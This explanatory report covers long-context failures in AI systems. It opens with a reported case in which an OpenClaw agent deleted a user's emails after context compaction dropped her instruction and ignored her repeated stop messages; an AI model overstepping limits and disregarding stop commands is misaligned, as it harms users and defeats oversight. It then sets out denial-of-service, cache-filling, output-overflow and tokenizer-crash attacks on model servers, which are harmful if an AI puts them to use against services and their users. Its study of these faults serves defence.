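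Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) wrote that it deleted her entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) gave a figure of more than 200. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails. The loss of the entire inbox seems unlikely, because the command in the screenshot excluded newer mail and the listed emails.

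All of these reports rely on Yue's account. The screenshots support her description of what the agent did, but the explanation that compaction caused it is her own. CoClaw, a commentary site, notes that the material it reviewed does not independently confirm this explanation. Settling the matter would require checking whether the instruction was missing from the summary.

The explanation is plausible because a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from February 2026 lists automatic compaction as on by default, and a large real inbox would fill the context window where a small test inbox would not. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged violating her instructions and apologised. That acknowledgement is weak evidence either way, because the agent could have learned about the rule from her later messages.

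Compaction alone also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. Her messages may not have reached the model in time, or the model may have received them and continued.

No attacker was needed. The instruction was Yue's, and the text that filled the window was her own mail.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and almost the same instruction, compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise deletion. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 afterwards.

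The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary dropped it. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A likely reason is that the summary still described the task as deletion. The word "continue" may also have contributed, since the sessions before compaction did not include it.

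### How often instructions survive

Two other experiments from 2026 used more capable models. Chen gave agents nine tasks, each with one rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and a later request that would break that rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents on long tasks, as well as real sessions between programmers and Claude Code.

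| Experiment | Instructions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, simulated office tasks | One rule per session | Violations rose from 0% to 30% after compaction |
| Wang and colleagues, 100,000-token histories | One constraint added to the first message | Summaries and other methods kept 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues, coding-agent sessions | 126 constraints from real software requests | The best method kept 28.6% |
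| Salle and colleagues, rebuilding a program | Three rules against cheating | The first summary kept about 69%, the tenth about 36% |
| Salle and colleagues, 44 real coding sessions | 269 constraints from users | Summaries kept 81% |

The figures of 17% and 81% can both be right because they come from very different situations. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and counted only constraints on how to do a task. They also made each long chat by joining about 128 unrelated or loosely related conversations, which makes it more understandable that a summary would omit a remark from the first one. But retention was also low in the research sessions, which were not joined together.

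Salle and colleagues counted every constraint in their real sessions, including descriptions of the product. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of those descriptions, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The overall loss of 19% rose to 24.5% when a different model judged the summaries, so the exact figures depend on the judge.

The number of rules lost also varies by model. When rebuilding programs, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. All three had a summary prompt that explicitly asked for constraints to keep.

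After ten compactions, 36% of rules remained, compared with the roughly 2% (0.69¹⁰) expected if each compaction had an independent 69% chance of keeping a rule. One reason for the difference is that the average combines a model that loses nearly all the rules at once with another that keeps most of them. The models also compacted at different rates, so the mix of models differs between the runs that reached a first summary and those that reached a tenth.

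Chen's experiments give the clearest evidence that the missing rule causes the violation. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when the agent had a long, uncompacted history. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when given a summary that omitted it, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. The choice of summariser also affected the result, as GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. An operator who switches to a cheaper summariser may therefore change how a well-behaved agent acts.

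Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but raised violations of general safety norms, such as a ban on revealing a customer's personal data, by only 6. Models learn many safety norms in training and can follow them even when the prompt doesn't state them, but a company's spending limit appears only in the prompt.

Chen required short summaries, which probably made the problem worse than it is in many products. Summaries limited to 300 words kept 88% of rules, while those limited to 15 words kept 23%. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept about 90% of constraints in some 10,000-token histories, and usually kept more when the constraints came late in the conversation. Calling a constraint important raised retention from 9% to 22% in one test.

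An operator who tracks only whether tasks succeed may not notice that an agent has lost its rules. Salle and colleagues found that the compaction threshold did not measurably affect scores for the two models with million-token windows whose runs compacted often enough to compare. A coding agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but those files won't contain a rule that was given only in the conversation. The cheating in these tests began before the first compaction, however, so the lost rules do not explain it.

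Pinning works for summaries as it does for a rolling history. When Chen put a rule in a system message that the software preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. When the same rule was in a user message, violations rose by 50 points. Chen also had the software copy the rule back into the prompt after each compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% for all seven models, while the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Even with the rule pinned, a forged operator message in the recent conversation led to violations in 17% of episodes.

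An instruction has to be identified before the software can pin it, and this is difficult when users give instructions in passing. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint it found to a separate list, which the software added after the summary. The lists captured more than 90% of constraints. On questions with two possible answers, the model's choices complied with the constraints 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% of the time without it, which is little better than guessing.

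## The memory, computing time and cost of long prompts

A prompt can strain the service that runs the model even if it fits in the context window and no instructions are lost. Longer prompts need more memory and computing time, which on a shared server can delay people who asked only a short question.

### Prefill and the KV cache

A language model processes text through a series of layers. In each layer, it calculates three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The attention mechanism compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to determine how much of each value to add in. This lets the model connect a pronoun at the end of a chapter to a name at the beginning.

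During prefill, the model does this for the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. It then writes the rest one token at a time, a stage called decoding. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token is added, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them.

The two stages strain different parts of the hardware. According to *VPP* (2026), a paper on faster processing of long prompts, prefill handles many tokens in parallel, so the chip's calculating speed usually limits how fast it runs. Decoding handles one token per step but has to read the stored cache each time, so memory speed limits it. Slow prefill makes users wait longer for the answer to start, and slow decoding makes the answer appear haltingly.

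### How much memory a prompt takes

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design:

bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because the server stores both a key and a value. Each layer runs several comparisons side by side, called heads, and the number of KV heads is how many separate sets of keys and values the layer keeps. The head size is how many numbers each key or value contains.

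For a model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), one token takes

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

A prompt of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 40 GiB, more than half the memory of a data-centre chip with 80 GB. *The Great Gatsby*, at 72,000 tokens, needs about 22 GiB. A token's text takes up about 4 bytes, so the cache is roughly 80,000 times the size of the text it represents. As a result, an upload limit in megabytes gives little idea of how much server memory the upload will use.

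A large cache also slows the answer. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the time for one decoding step as a fixed part plus the time to read the caches of all running requests. If the memory delivers 4 TiB per second, reading 40 GiB adds about 10 milliseconds to every step. The server usually generates the next token for many users in the same step, so they all wait the extra 10 milliseconds.

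### How much computation prefill takes

For a standard dense model, in which every token passes through all the model's weights, prefill takes approximately this many operations:

2Pn + 2Ldn²

Here P is the number of parameters (learned weights), n is the number of tokens, L is the number of layers and d is the model width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model).

The 2Pn term is the number of operations needed to pass the text through the weights. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token. The 2Ldn² term is the number of operations needed for attention. For one pair of tokens in one layer, comparing the query with the key takes about 2d operations, and adding in the value takes another 2d. A token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens (causal attention), so a prompt has about n²/2 pairs. Multiplying 4d by n²/2 and by L gives 2Ldn².

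With P = 70 billion, L = 80 and d = 8,192, the two parts are equal at

n = P ÷ (L × d) = 70,000,000,000 ÷ 655,360 ≈ 107,000 tokens

Doubling the prompt roughly doubles the number of operations when the prompt is well below this length, and nearly quadruples it when the prompt is well above. The table gives operations in quadrillions (10¹⁵), and its last column assumes hardware that sustains 2 quadrillion operations per second.

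| Prompt length in tokens | Weights | Attention | Total | KV cache | Prefill time |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 3 GiB | 0.8 seconds |
| 100,000 | 14 | 13 | 27 | 31 GiB | 14 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 140 | 1,311 | 1,451 | 305 GiB | 12 minutes |

Increasing a prompt from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens raises the total computation about 18-fold. Increasing it from 10,000 to a million multiplies the memory by 100 and the computation by about 950. A commercial service could hardly keep people waiting for 12 minutes, so a provider with a million-token window needs more chips per request, a form of attention that takes less computation, or both.

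### Newer attention designs

The example model already saves memory by using grouped-query attention. Its width of 8,192 is divided into 64 query heads of size 128, which share 8 sets of keys and values. If each query head had its own set, a token would take 2.5 MiB instead of 320 KiB, and 131,072 tokens would take 320 GiB. Sharing does not change the attention part of the computing formula, because every query head still makes all its comparisons.

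Other designs reduce the number of comparisons. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. If 60 of the 80 layers use a window of 4,096 tokens and the other 20 attend to all earlier tokens, the cache for 131,072 tokens shrinks from 40 GiB to about 11 GiB, and prefill for a million tokens takes about a third of the operations. The computation in those 20 layers still grows with the square of the prompt length, so the same problem returns with longer prompts. In sparse attention, each token attends to a selection of earlier ones. Some models replace most attention layers with layers that keep a summary of fixed size. A model can also store its keys and values in compressed form.

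Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the 2Pn part and makes attention a larger share of the computation. In a model with the same layers and width that used 20 billion parameters per token, attention would match the 2Pn part at about 31,000 tokens instead of 107,000.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep these design figures private for their main models, so outsiders can apply the formulas exactly only to open models. For closed models, an assessor has to measure how the time to the first token grows with prompt length.

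### A long request on a shared server

Suppose a server runs the example model and has 160 GiB of memory left for KV caches after loading the weights. At 320 KiB per token, that memory holds 524,288 tokens. One hundred people are in conversations of 4,000 tokens each, which leaves room for 124,288 more. Someone then submits a text of 131,072 tokens, which is too long to fit in the remaining memory.

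The text is within the model's limit, so the server does not reject it. But it needs 40 GiB of memory and only about 38 GiB is free, so it has to wait in the queue.

What happens next depends on how the server manages its queue. Wang, Fan and colleagues tested vLLM, a widely used open-source server, which by default admits requests strictly in order of arrival. A 200-token question that arrives after the long text would fit easily in the free memory, but it has to wait until the server admits the long text. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. In this example, the blocking ends when two of the conversations finish and free enough memory for another 8,000 tokens.

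The long text then fills nearly all the free space, leaving room for only 1,216 more tokens. The other 98 conversations each add one token per step, so memory runs out after about 12 steps unless one of them finishes first. The server then has to evict a request already in progress (preemption). By default, vLLM evicts the most recently admitted request. According to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the current version discards the evicted request's cache and recalculates it later, which the developers found involves less overhead than copying it to slower memory and back.

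In this example the long text is the newest request, so the server evicts it. If the server had finished the text's prefill, it would have to repeat about 20 seconds of work at the rate in the table. If the server had admitted a short question after the long text, it would have evicted the question first.

Long waits can also cause a timeout, in which the user's app gives up on the request. If the app automatically tries again, the server may have to repeat the prefill. A server that does not notice the broken connection can also finish the abandoned request.

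An out-of-memory failure is more abrupt. vLLM reserves its cache memory in advance and evicts requests when that space is full. A simpler program, such as a script on a personal computer, may allocate memory as it runs and stop with an error when none is left, ending every request it was handling. Inefficient attention software can cause this failure early. If it stores every comparison between 131,072 tokens in a table of 16-bit numbers, one head in one layer needs 32 GiB. Modern attention software avoids storing that table.

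Servers can also fail through programming errors. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a fault in vLLM that let a valid request increase other users' wait for the first token 1,361-fold.

### Chunked prefill

A server that runs a long prefill in one piece makes other users wait until it finishes. Hsieh, Zong and colleagues (2026) write in *FlowPrefill* that a single long request can occupy a chip for hundreds of milliseconds. The formula gives longer times for very long prompts, such as about two and a half seconds for a prompt of 32,768 tokens to Llama 3 8B, a small open model they tested on an Nvidia A100 chip, even at the chip's peak speed.

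*Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026) measured how an additional request delays sessions already in progress. The experimenters had four sessions generate answers to 300-token prompts, and after three seconds they sent one additional request. In all nine runs, all four sessions paused at the same time, and longer additional prompts caused longer pauses. The paper separates the time the server spends on a prefill from the total time other users lose. If a prefill takes 2 seconds and holds up four sessions, the server spends 2 seconds on it while users lose a total of 8 session-seconds, so the same prompt does more harm on a busier server.

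Chunked prefill splits a long prompt into pieces so that the server can keep generating answers for other users while it processes the prompt. vLLM enables it by default where possible. At each step, the server first schedules the next token for every user already receiving an answer, then uses the rest of a fixed token budget for pieces of waiting prompts.

With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the example model processes a 100,000-token prompt in 49 steps. Other users get a token at every step instead of waiting 14 seconds for the next one. Later steps take longer because each chunk also has to attend to everything before it. By the formula, the first chunk takes about 0.15 seconds and the last about 0.41.

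The best chunk size depends on whose delay matters most. vLLM's documentation recommends a small token budget, such as 2,048, for smoother answers and a larger one for a shorter wait before an answer starts. It recommends more than 8,192 tokens for the most total work per second, especially for small models on large chips. Hsieh and colleagues found that very small chunks waste a lot of capacity because each gives the chip too little work to keep it busy, and the chip has to start more operations and reread the growing cache for every chunk.

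Some providers run prefill and decoding on separate machines. A long prompt then no longer interrupts answers in progress, but it competes with every other prompt for the prefill machines, and Hsieh and colleagues point out that this can make the queue there worse. Their system, FlowPrefill, can interrupt a long prefill between operations when a more urgent request arrives. In their tests, it handled up to 5.6 times as many requests as existing systems while meeting its response-time targets.

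### Measurements of deliberate attacks

Wang, Fan and colleagues tested attacks on other users of a shared server by filling its memory with long answers rather than long prompts. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a chip with 48 GB of memory. When half to three quarters of the requests came from an attacker trying to prolong the model's answers, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. The server updates its group of running requests at every step, so a short request can enter and leave while a long one continues.

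An attack designed to keep the cache full raised the average wait for the first token from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds. The slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited more than six and a half minutes. On Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, the average wait rose from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds. The attack on Qwen3-8B took 180 requests and would have cost about $0.75 at the prices the researchers assumed.

Wang, Fan and colleagues conclude that the older attacks, which only prolong answers, are largely ineffective against modern servers, but their results are mixed. One of the older attacks raised the average wait to 10.55 seconds on Gemma and 13.29 seconds on a small DeepSeek model, where it did more damage than the plain-text version of the new attack. In their data, whether the server had to evict anything predicts the wait better than whether the attack is old or new. The attack that caused no evictions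 left the wait almost unchanged on all three models, and every attack that caused evictions raised it to at least 0.85 seconds.

Long prompts should be able to fill the same memory. By the memory formula, Qwen3-8B takes 144 KiB per token, so the server had room for roughly 180,000 tokens across all its users, about two and a half times the length of *The Great Gatsby*. Long prompts may also do some harm before the memory is full. The researchers prove that, on a server with spare capacity, one attacking request adds at most this much to another user's average wait:

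extra wait ≤ prefill time of the attacking request ÷ number of requests the server runs at once

This bound depends on the length of the attacker's prompt, through its prefill time, but not on the length of the answer. With a 14-second prefill and 16 simultaneous requests, the delay is at most about 0.9 seconds. The experiment did not vary prompt length to test how close a real server comes to this limit.

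The attack also relied on a fairly unprotected server, which didn't limit how much cache one customer could hold or let small requests pass large ones in the queue. With the strength of the attack fixed, going from two chips to four greatly reduced the delays, and using eight neutralised the attack. A large provider would probably be much harder to slow down than a company that runs one model on one machine.

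### Prompt caching and prices

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt or a document under discussion. Prompt caching (also called prefix caching) keeps the KV cache for that opening text, so the server processes only what comes after it. The match has to start at the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. If a program puts the current time at the top of its prompt, the server may have to process the whole document below it again with each request.

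Suppose the server has stored the cache for a 100,000-token document and a user asks a 200-token question about it. The example model then needs about 340 times fewer operations than it would to process the whole text. The saving in time is smaller because the server may have to fetch the cache, about 31 GiB in this case, from another machine. *CALVO* (2026) reports tests in which loading a stored cache over a network cut the wait for the first token by more than 88% compared with recalculating it.

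Caching mainly helps honest users, who tend to ask several questions about one text. An attacker can avoid it by sending a different long text each time, which forces a full prefill. If the server makes room by discarding the least recently used caches, these texts can also displace other users' cached documents. Those users then have to wait for a full prefill with their next question.

Prices also discourage long prompts, but they do not rise in proportion to the computation required. At a flat price per token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs ten times as much as one of 10,000 but requires 18 times as much computation in the example model. A prompt of a million tokens requires more than five times as much computation per token as one of 100,000. Some providers have charged a higher rate for prompts above a certain length, which narrows the gap between price and computation and gives customers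 a reason to keep their prompts short.

Long conversations also cost more than their length suggests, because the software resends the history at every turn. If each turn adds t tokens, k turns send a total of

t × k × (k + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

A chat that grows by 2,000 tokens per turn sends 10.1 million input tokens over 100 turns, because each turn resends the conversation so far, although the finished conversation contains only 200,000 tokens. Prompt caching reduces the cost of the resent text.

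These costs restrain an attacker only if the attacker pays them, as when someone sends long prompts through their own API account. If someone pastes novels into a company's free support chatbot, the company pays. A service that adds capacity automatically may stay fast for everyone while its costs climb.

### OWASP's resource-exhaustion categories

Security specialists call this kind of financial attack "denial of wallet". It appears in the work of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common security risks many companies use as a checklist. Two editions of OWASP's list for language model applications cover resource exhaustion.

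The earlier entry, OWASP's *LLM04*, has the title "Model Denial of Service" and gives seven scenarios. Four of them involve the size of the input:

| Scenario in the earlier entry | Main cost to the service |
| --- | --- |
| A stream of inputs larger than the context window | Counting tokens if the server rejects them, or a full-window prefill each time if it truncates them |
| A series of inputs just below the limit | A nearly full-window prefill and KV cache for each one |
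| Input that makes the software expand the context again and again | A longer prefill at each round, unless caching helps |
| A flood of inputs of different lengths, close to the limit | Long prefills, plus any inefficiency in grouping uneven requests |

The other scenarios are repeated difficult requests, a web page whose text leads an AI tool to request many more pages, and a real incident at the software company Sourcegraph, in which an intruder used a leaked administrator token to change the limits on API use.

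Inputs larger than the context window can make a model consume excessive resources, as OWASP says, but not if the server rejects them before the model runs. Inputs just below the limit usually take more memory and computing time, because the server accepts them and processes them in full. Sending many such inputs can exhaust the server's memory and computing time, which separate requests share. OWASP describes the aim as exhausting the available context window capacity, but each request has its own context window.

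OWASP's later entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers any application that lets people run a model excessively and without control. It retains the earlier entry's floods of inputs and inputs that exceed the context window, and adds denial of wallet. It also covers querying a model many times to copy it, which takes intellectual property without necessarily slowing the service. Its first scenario is an unusually large input that uses so much memory and processor time that the system slows down or crashes.

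The broader category suits current systems better, since a million-token prompt can be within every published limit and still use a lot of resources. But neither entry includes measurements or a recommended maximum number of tokens. Operators have to work out that maximum from the memory and speed of their system before setting limits and quotas.

### Short prompts that lead to long answers

The answer also takes up space in the KV cache. If the example model writes 128,000 tokens in reply to a single sentence, the cache grows to about 39 GiB, almost as much as for a prompt of that length. Generating that answer takes about 43 minutes at 50 tokens per second, whereas prefill for a prompt of the same length takes about 20 seconds at the rate in the table.

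In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) measured how easily ordinary requests, with no technical tricks, produce very long answers, an effect they call "overflow". Four of their nine strategies ask for thousands of items, every member of an enormous category, a story without an end, or the full text of an old book. The other five ask for every step of a long calculation, several layers of detail on each item, an extended role-play, a whole document converted to another format, or text made of characters that take up many tokens.

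The researchers tested nine models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Claude Sonnet model and six small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model answered 100 prompts per strategy four times, giving 3,600 answers in all, plus 400 answers to ordinary requests from a public collection of assistant conversations. The researchers capped each answer at 5,000 tokens. They then measured the shares of answers that passed 1,000 tokens, passed 3,000 tokens and reached the cap, and called these shares cap-saturation rates.

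Most strategies pushed many answers past 1,000 tokens on most models. The moderate and severe strategies differed in how often answers reached 3,000 tokens. The two strategies that most often produced answers at the cap were demanding an explicit, very large length and using text that takes up many tokens. Requests for endless text, long quotations and layers of detail also produced many very long answers. Requests for every member of a vast category did so less often, partly because the models declined between 45% and 93% of them.

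Several models refused a request but still wrote almost to the cap, adding explanations or a partial attempt at the task. GPT-5 declined 10% of the requests that specified a large output length, while Gemma 2 9B declined 78%.

At least 23% of GPT-5's ordinary answers must have been longer than 1,000 tokens, because they averaged 1,933 tokens with a cap of 5,000. An operator who sets an alarm at 1,000 tokens would therefore get many false alarms with a model like this. Feiglin and colleagues describe the rates for ordinary requests as low at every threshold, which cannot be right for GPT-5 at 1,000 tokens.

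The researchers also added a sentence to each prompt asking the model to be concise and precise. This reminder shortened the answers to most strategies but had less effect on token-heavy text, and GPT-5 still wrote some very long answers. They then measured how the reminder affected answers to ordinary requests, using another model to judge whether each answer was complete.

| Model | Average tokens without reminder | With reminder | Full answers without reminder | With reminder |
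| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 | 70 | 78.2% | 32.8% |

For most of these models, the reminder has a serious drawback as a defence, because it restrains a few users by giving everyone shorter and often less complete answers. Most of the answers that were no longer full became partial rather than failing. The judging may exaggerate the loss, though. The judge's instructions, as Feiglin and colleagues print them, have a place for the answer but not the question, and a short answer can easily look incomplete without the question. However, the researchers checked 100 of the judgements by hand and report high agreement.

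## Faults in tokenizers, servers and interfaces set off by long inputs

Before a model can start prefill, other programs have to display the text, receive it over the network and split it into tokens. A mistake in any of these programs can make an assistant fail on a long input that the model itself could have handled. Programmers have made the same mistakes in other software for decades. Assistants are especially exposed because a service with a million-token window lets strangers send it megabytes of text.

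### Four kinds of crash

People use the word "crash" for failures with different consequences. A browser tab can freeze or close while the server keeps running, which affects only the person using that tab. A request can fail with an error while the server keeps answering other users. The server program can also stop, which cuts off all its users until it restarts.

Memory corruption, as in a buffer overflow, is more serious than the other three failures, which do not in themselves let an attacker run code. Corrupted memory may cause the program to stop, continue with damaged data, or run code that an attacker has chosen.

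The same oversized prompt can cause a failed request in one program and stop the whole server in another, as described in a fix that a contributor proposed for llamafile (2025). llamafile combines a model and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers, in a single file. When llama.cpp runs by itself, it responds to an oversized prompt with a server error (code 500). In llamafile, a sum involving the prompt's length became too large for the variable that held it, and the whole server stopped. Anyone who could reach the server could cause this without logging in. The proposed fix checks the length before the addition, so that only the request fails.

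### Processing time that grows with the square of the length

Suppose a program takes 0.1 seconds to prepare a text of 10,000 characters. If its running time grows in proportion to the length, a text of 1 million characters takes 10 seconds. If the time grows with the square of the length, the same text takes

0.1 × (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000)² = 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 seconds

or nearly 17 minutes. A developer who tests only with 10,000 characters cannot tell the two programs apart.

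Such growth is part of the model's design in attention, but in the software that prepares the prompt it usually comes from an inefficient loop, which a programmer can rewrite without changing the result.

Versions 0.8.0 to 0.8.4 of the vLLM server had a loop like this in their code for Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft model that accepts images and sound. A prompt for this model contains a short marker where each image or recording belongs, and the software replaces each marker with a run of tokens. According to OSV's *GHSA-vc6m-hm49-g9qg* (2025), an entry in a public database of faults in open-source software, every replacement copied the entire list of tokens. With 10,000 markers, this takes about 100 million operations.

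This figure leaves out the growth of the list as markers are replaced. If each marker turns into 100 tokens, the list grows from 10,000 tokens to 1 million, with an average length of about half a million. The 10,000 replacements then copy about 5 billion tokens in total.

The entry includes measured times for inputs of increasing size:

| Input size | Time in seconds | Increase over the previous row |
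| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100 | 0.002 | |
| 200 | 0.007 | 3.5 times |
| 400 | 0.028 | 4.0 times |
| 800 | 0.136 | 4.9 times |
| 1,600 | 0.616 | 4.5 times |
| 3,200 | 2.707 | 4.4 times |
| 6,400 | 11.854 | 4.4 times |

OSV calls this growth exponential in one place and quadratic in another. Quadratic is the better description, because doubling the input multiplies the time by about four each time, whereas under exponential growth that factor would increase with each doubling. At the measured rate, an input of size 10,000 would take about half a minute.

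The fault is CVE-2025-46560 in the public CVE list of security faults. Its record, MITRE's *vLLM phi4mm* (2025), rates it as medium severity, at 6.5 out of 10. An attacker with only basic access could use it over a network to make the service unavailable, but could not read or change any data. The record files the fault under inefficient regular expressions (a way of describing text patterns), although the cause was list copying. The developers fixed it in version 0.8.5. The OSV entry recommends going through the old list once and writing a new one along the way.

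A pasted novel would not have triggered this fault, because it contains no image or sound markers. Plain text can cause similar delays in a tokenizer, however, and many applications run the tokenizer to check whether a text is too long, so the length check itself can tie up the service.

In *A warning about tiktoken, BPE, and OpenAI models*, Willison (2024) passed on a warning from the programmer Tom MacWright about tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library. Tiktoken's running time grew faster than the length of the input, so someone could disrupt a service by sending it a string of 100,000 characters. Willison advised developers to cut text to a maximum number of characters before counting its tokens.

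The way tiktoken works explains why it is slow on some long texts but not others. It first splits the text into pieces, most of them about a word long. It then applies byte-pair encoding to each piece, starting from single bytes and repeatedly joining the neighbouring pair that ranks highest in its vocabulary. A simple version of this method rescans the whole piece after each join, so a piece of n bytes can take about n² steps.

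A novel of 300,000 characters might split into 60,000 pieces of 5 characters each. By this estimate, they take

60,000 × 5² = 1.5 million steps

If the same number of characters formed one unbroken piece, it would take

300,000² = 90 billion steps

which is 60,000 times as many. Ordinary prose therefore stays fast at almost any length, and a developer who tests only with books will not find the problem.

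Newer versions of tiktoken may have fixed this problem. A similar tokenizer, whose source code is on Docs.rs, uses a faster method for pieces with a length of 500 or more, and according to a comment in the code, tiktoken uses the same threshold. This is indirect evidence about tiktoken, so developers who rely on the library should time their installed version.

### Pattern matching and the stack

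Many tokenizers use regular expressions to split text into pieces. The program that applies these patterns, called a matcher, may have to backtrack, which means returning to an earlier position and trying another way to fit a pattern to the text. A long stretch of text can require a very large number of attempts, and some matchers stop with an error after a fixed number.

The tiktoken developers changed their patterns in version 0.8.0 to limit backtracking, according to a copy of the changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*. The contributor's notes on GitHub include a check that a million-character string is unchanged after encoding and decoding.

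A matcher can also run out of stack, the region of memory in which a program keeps track of the functions it has started but not finished. When a function calls itself (recursion), each nested call takes up more of the stack. Linux commonly gives a program 8 MiB. If a matcher makes one nested call for each character and each call needs 200 bytes, the stack is full after

8,388,608 ÷ 200 ≈ 42,000 characters

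or about a seventh of *The Great Gatsby*. Adding memory to the computer does not help, because the stack has its own limit. The operating system normally stops a program that goes past it. This failure is called a stack overflow, but it differs from the buffer overflows that attackers use to take control, since the program usually stops before it can overwrite anything useful to them.

One confirmed case is a stack overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer. The code that splits text for byte-pair tokenizers called itself until the stack was full. People investigating another fault in the tokenizer found the overflow by accident, and the project's security advisory, *GHSA-7rxv-5jhh-j6xx*, includes their account.

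The advisory attributes the crash to infinite recursion. But infinite recursion would crash the program on short prompts too, so the number of nested calls probably grew with the length of the text. The investigators were working with a prompt of about two billion tokens and did not give a minimum length for the crash. The severity score in the public record applies to the other fault.

Long inputs could still crash llama.cpp in 2026. In *unicode*, the contributor nhs000 (2026) added separate pattern-matching code for the tokenizer of Qwen2, a family of open models from Alibaba, to fix a segmentation fault on long input. In a segmentation fault, the operating system stops a program that tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use. A full stack is one common cause. A reviewer approved the change on 6 April and the project merged it.

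### Integer errors and memory corruption

Programs usually store a whole number in a fixed number of bits, and a number that is too large can turn into a different one. An 8-bit variable that allows negative numbers holds values from −128 to 127. If a program puts 200 in it, the variable holds

200 − 256 = −56

Suppose a program has a buffer for 10 tokens and rejects any longer text. It receives a text of 200 tokens but stores the count as −56. Because −56 is less than 10, the text passes the check, and the program copies all 200 tokens into the buffer.

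Versions of llama.cpp before b5721 had this error. They checked the token count as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 2,147,483,647. If a text produced more tokens than that, the count became negative, the text passed the check, and the program wrote past the end of the buffer. The buffer was in the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. The heap can also hold addresses that determine what code runs next. The llama.cpp advisory lists running an attacker's code as a possible consequence, but its published demonstration only triggers the overflow.

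No book comes near the required length. *War and Peace* is 870,000 tokens long, so someone would have to paste it in about 2,470 times. The text would take up more than 2 GB even if every character were a separate token, and about 8.6 GB at the usual 4 characters per token. Even a generous request-size limit of 1 GB would stop it in either case.

The investigators also had to use llama.cpp's newer option for formatting chat messages, because a standard safety check on the older path rejects a text this large. They needed a model with a different type of tokenizer as well, because with a byte-pair tokenizer the stack overflow crashed the program before it reached the faulty copying step.

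MITRE's *llama.cpp tokenizer signed vs. unsigned heap overflow* (2025) lists the fault as CVE-2025-52566 and gives it a high severity score of 8.6. SUSE, a Linux distributor, also lists a score of 8.8 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. MITRE's record rates the attack's complexity as low, which is hard to reconcile with the need for an input of several gigabytes and a particular combination of settings. The high score makes more sense as a measure of the damage a successful attack could do. The record also classes the attack as local, meaning that the attacker needs some way to get the text into a program on the machine, and as requiring another person to take part, for instance by opening a file.

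llama.cpp's fix, *vocab : prevent tokenizer overflow*, makes the program return an error when the number of tokens reaches the 32-bit limit. It checks the count after the tokenizer has finished, so it cannot prevent a stack overflow while the tokenizer is running.

A second memory fault in llama.cpp, CVE-2026-21869, can be triggered with far less text. When a conversation fills the context window, the llama.cpp server can make room by discarding a block of older tokens and moving the remaining ones up, which is called context shifting. The request can specify how many tokens to discard, and according to NVD's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), the server did not check that this number was valid. If the number was invalid and the context was full, the server calculated the wrong positions and wrote outside the buffer, which could crash the program or let an attacker run code.

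A long input triggers this fault only if the request also contains the invalid number, so someone who pastes a novel into a chatbot would not set it off by accident. An attacker who can only type into a chat box may be unable to supply that number, because the application writes the rest of the request. The danger is greatest for operators who let outsiders send requests directly to the server.

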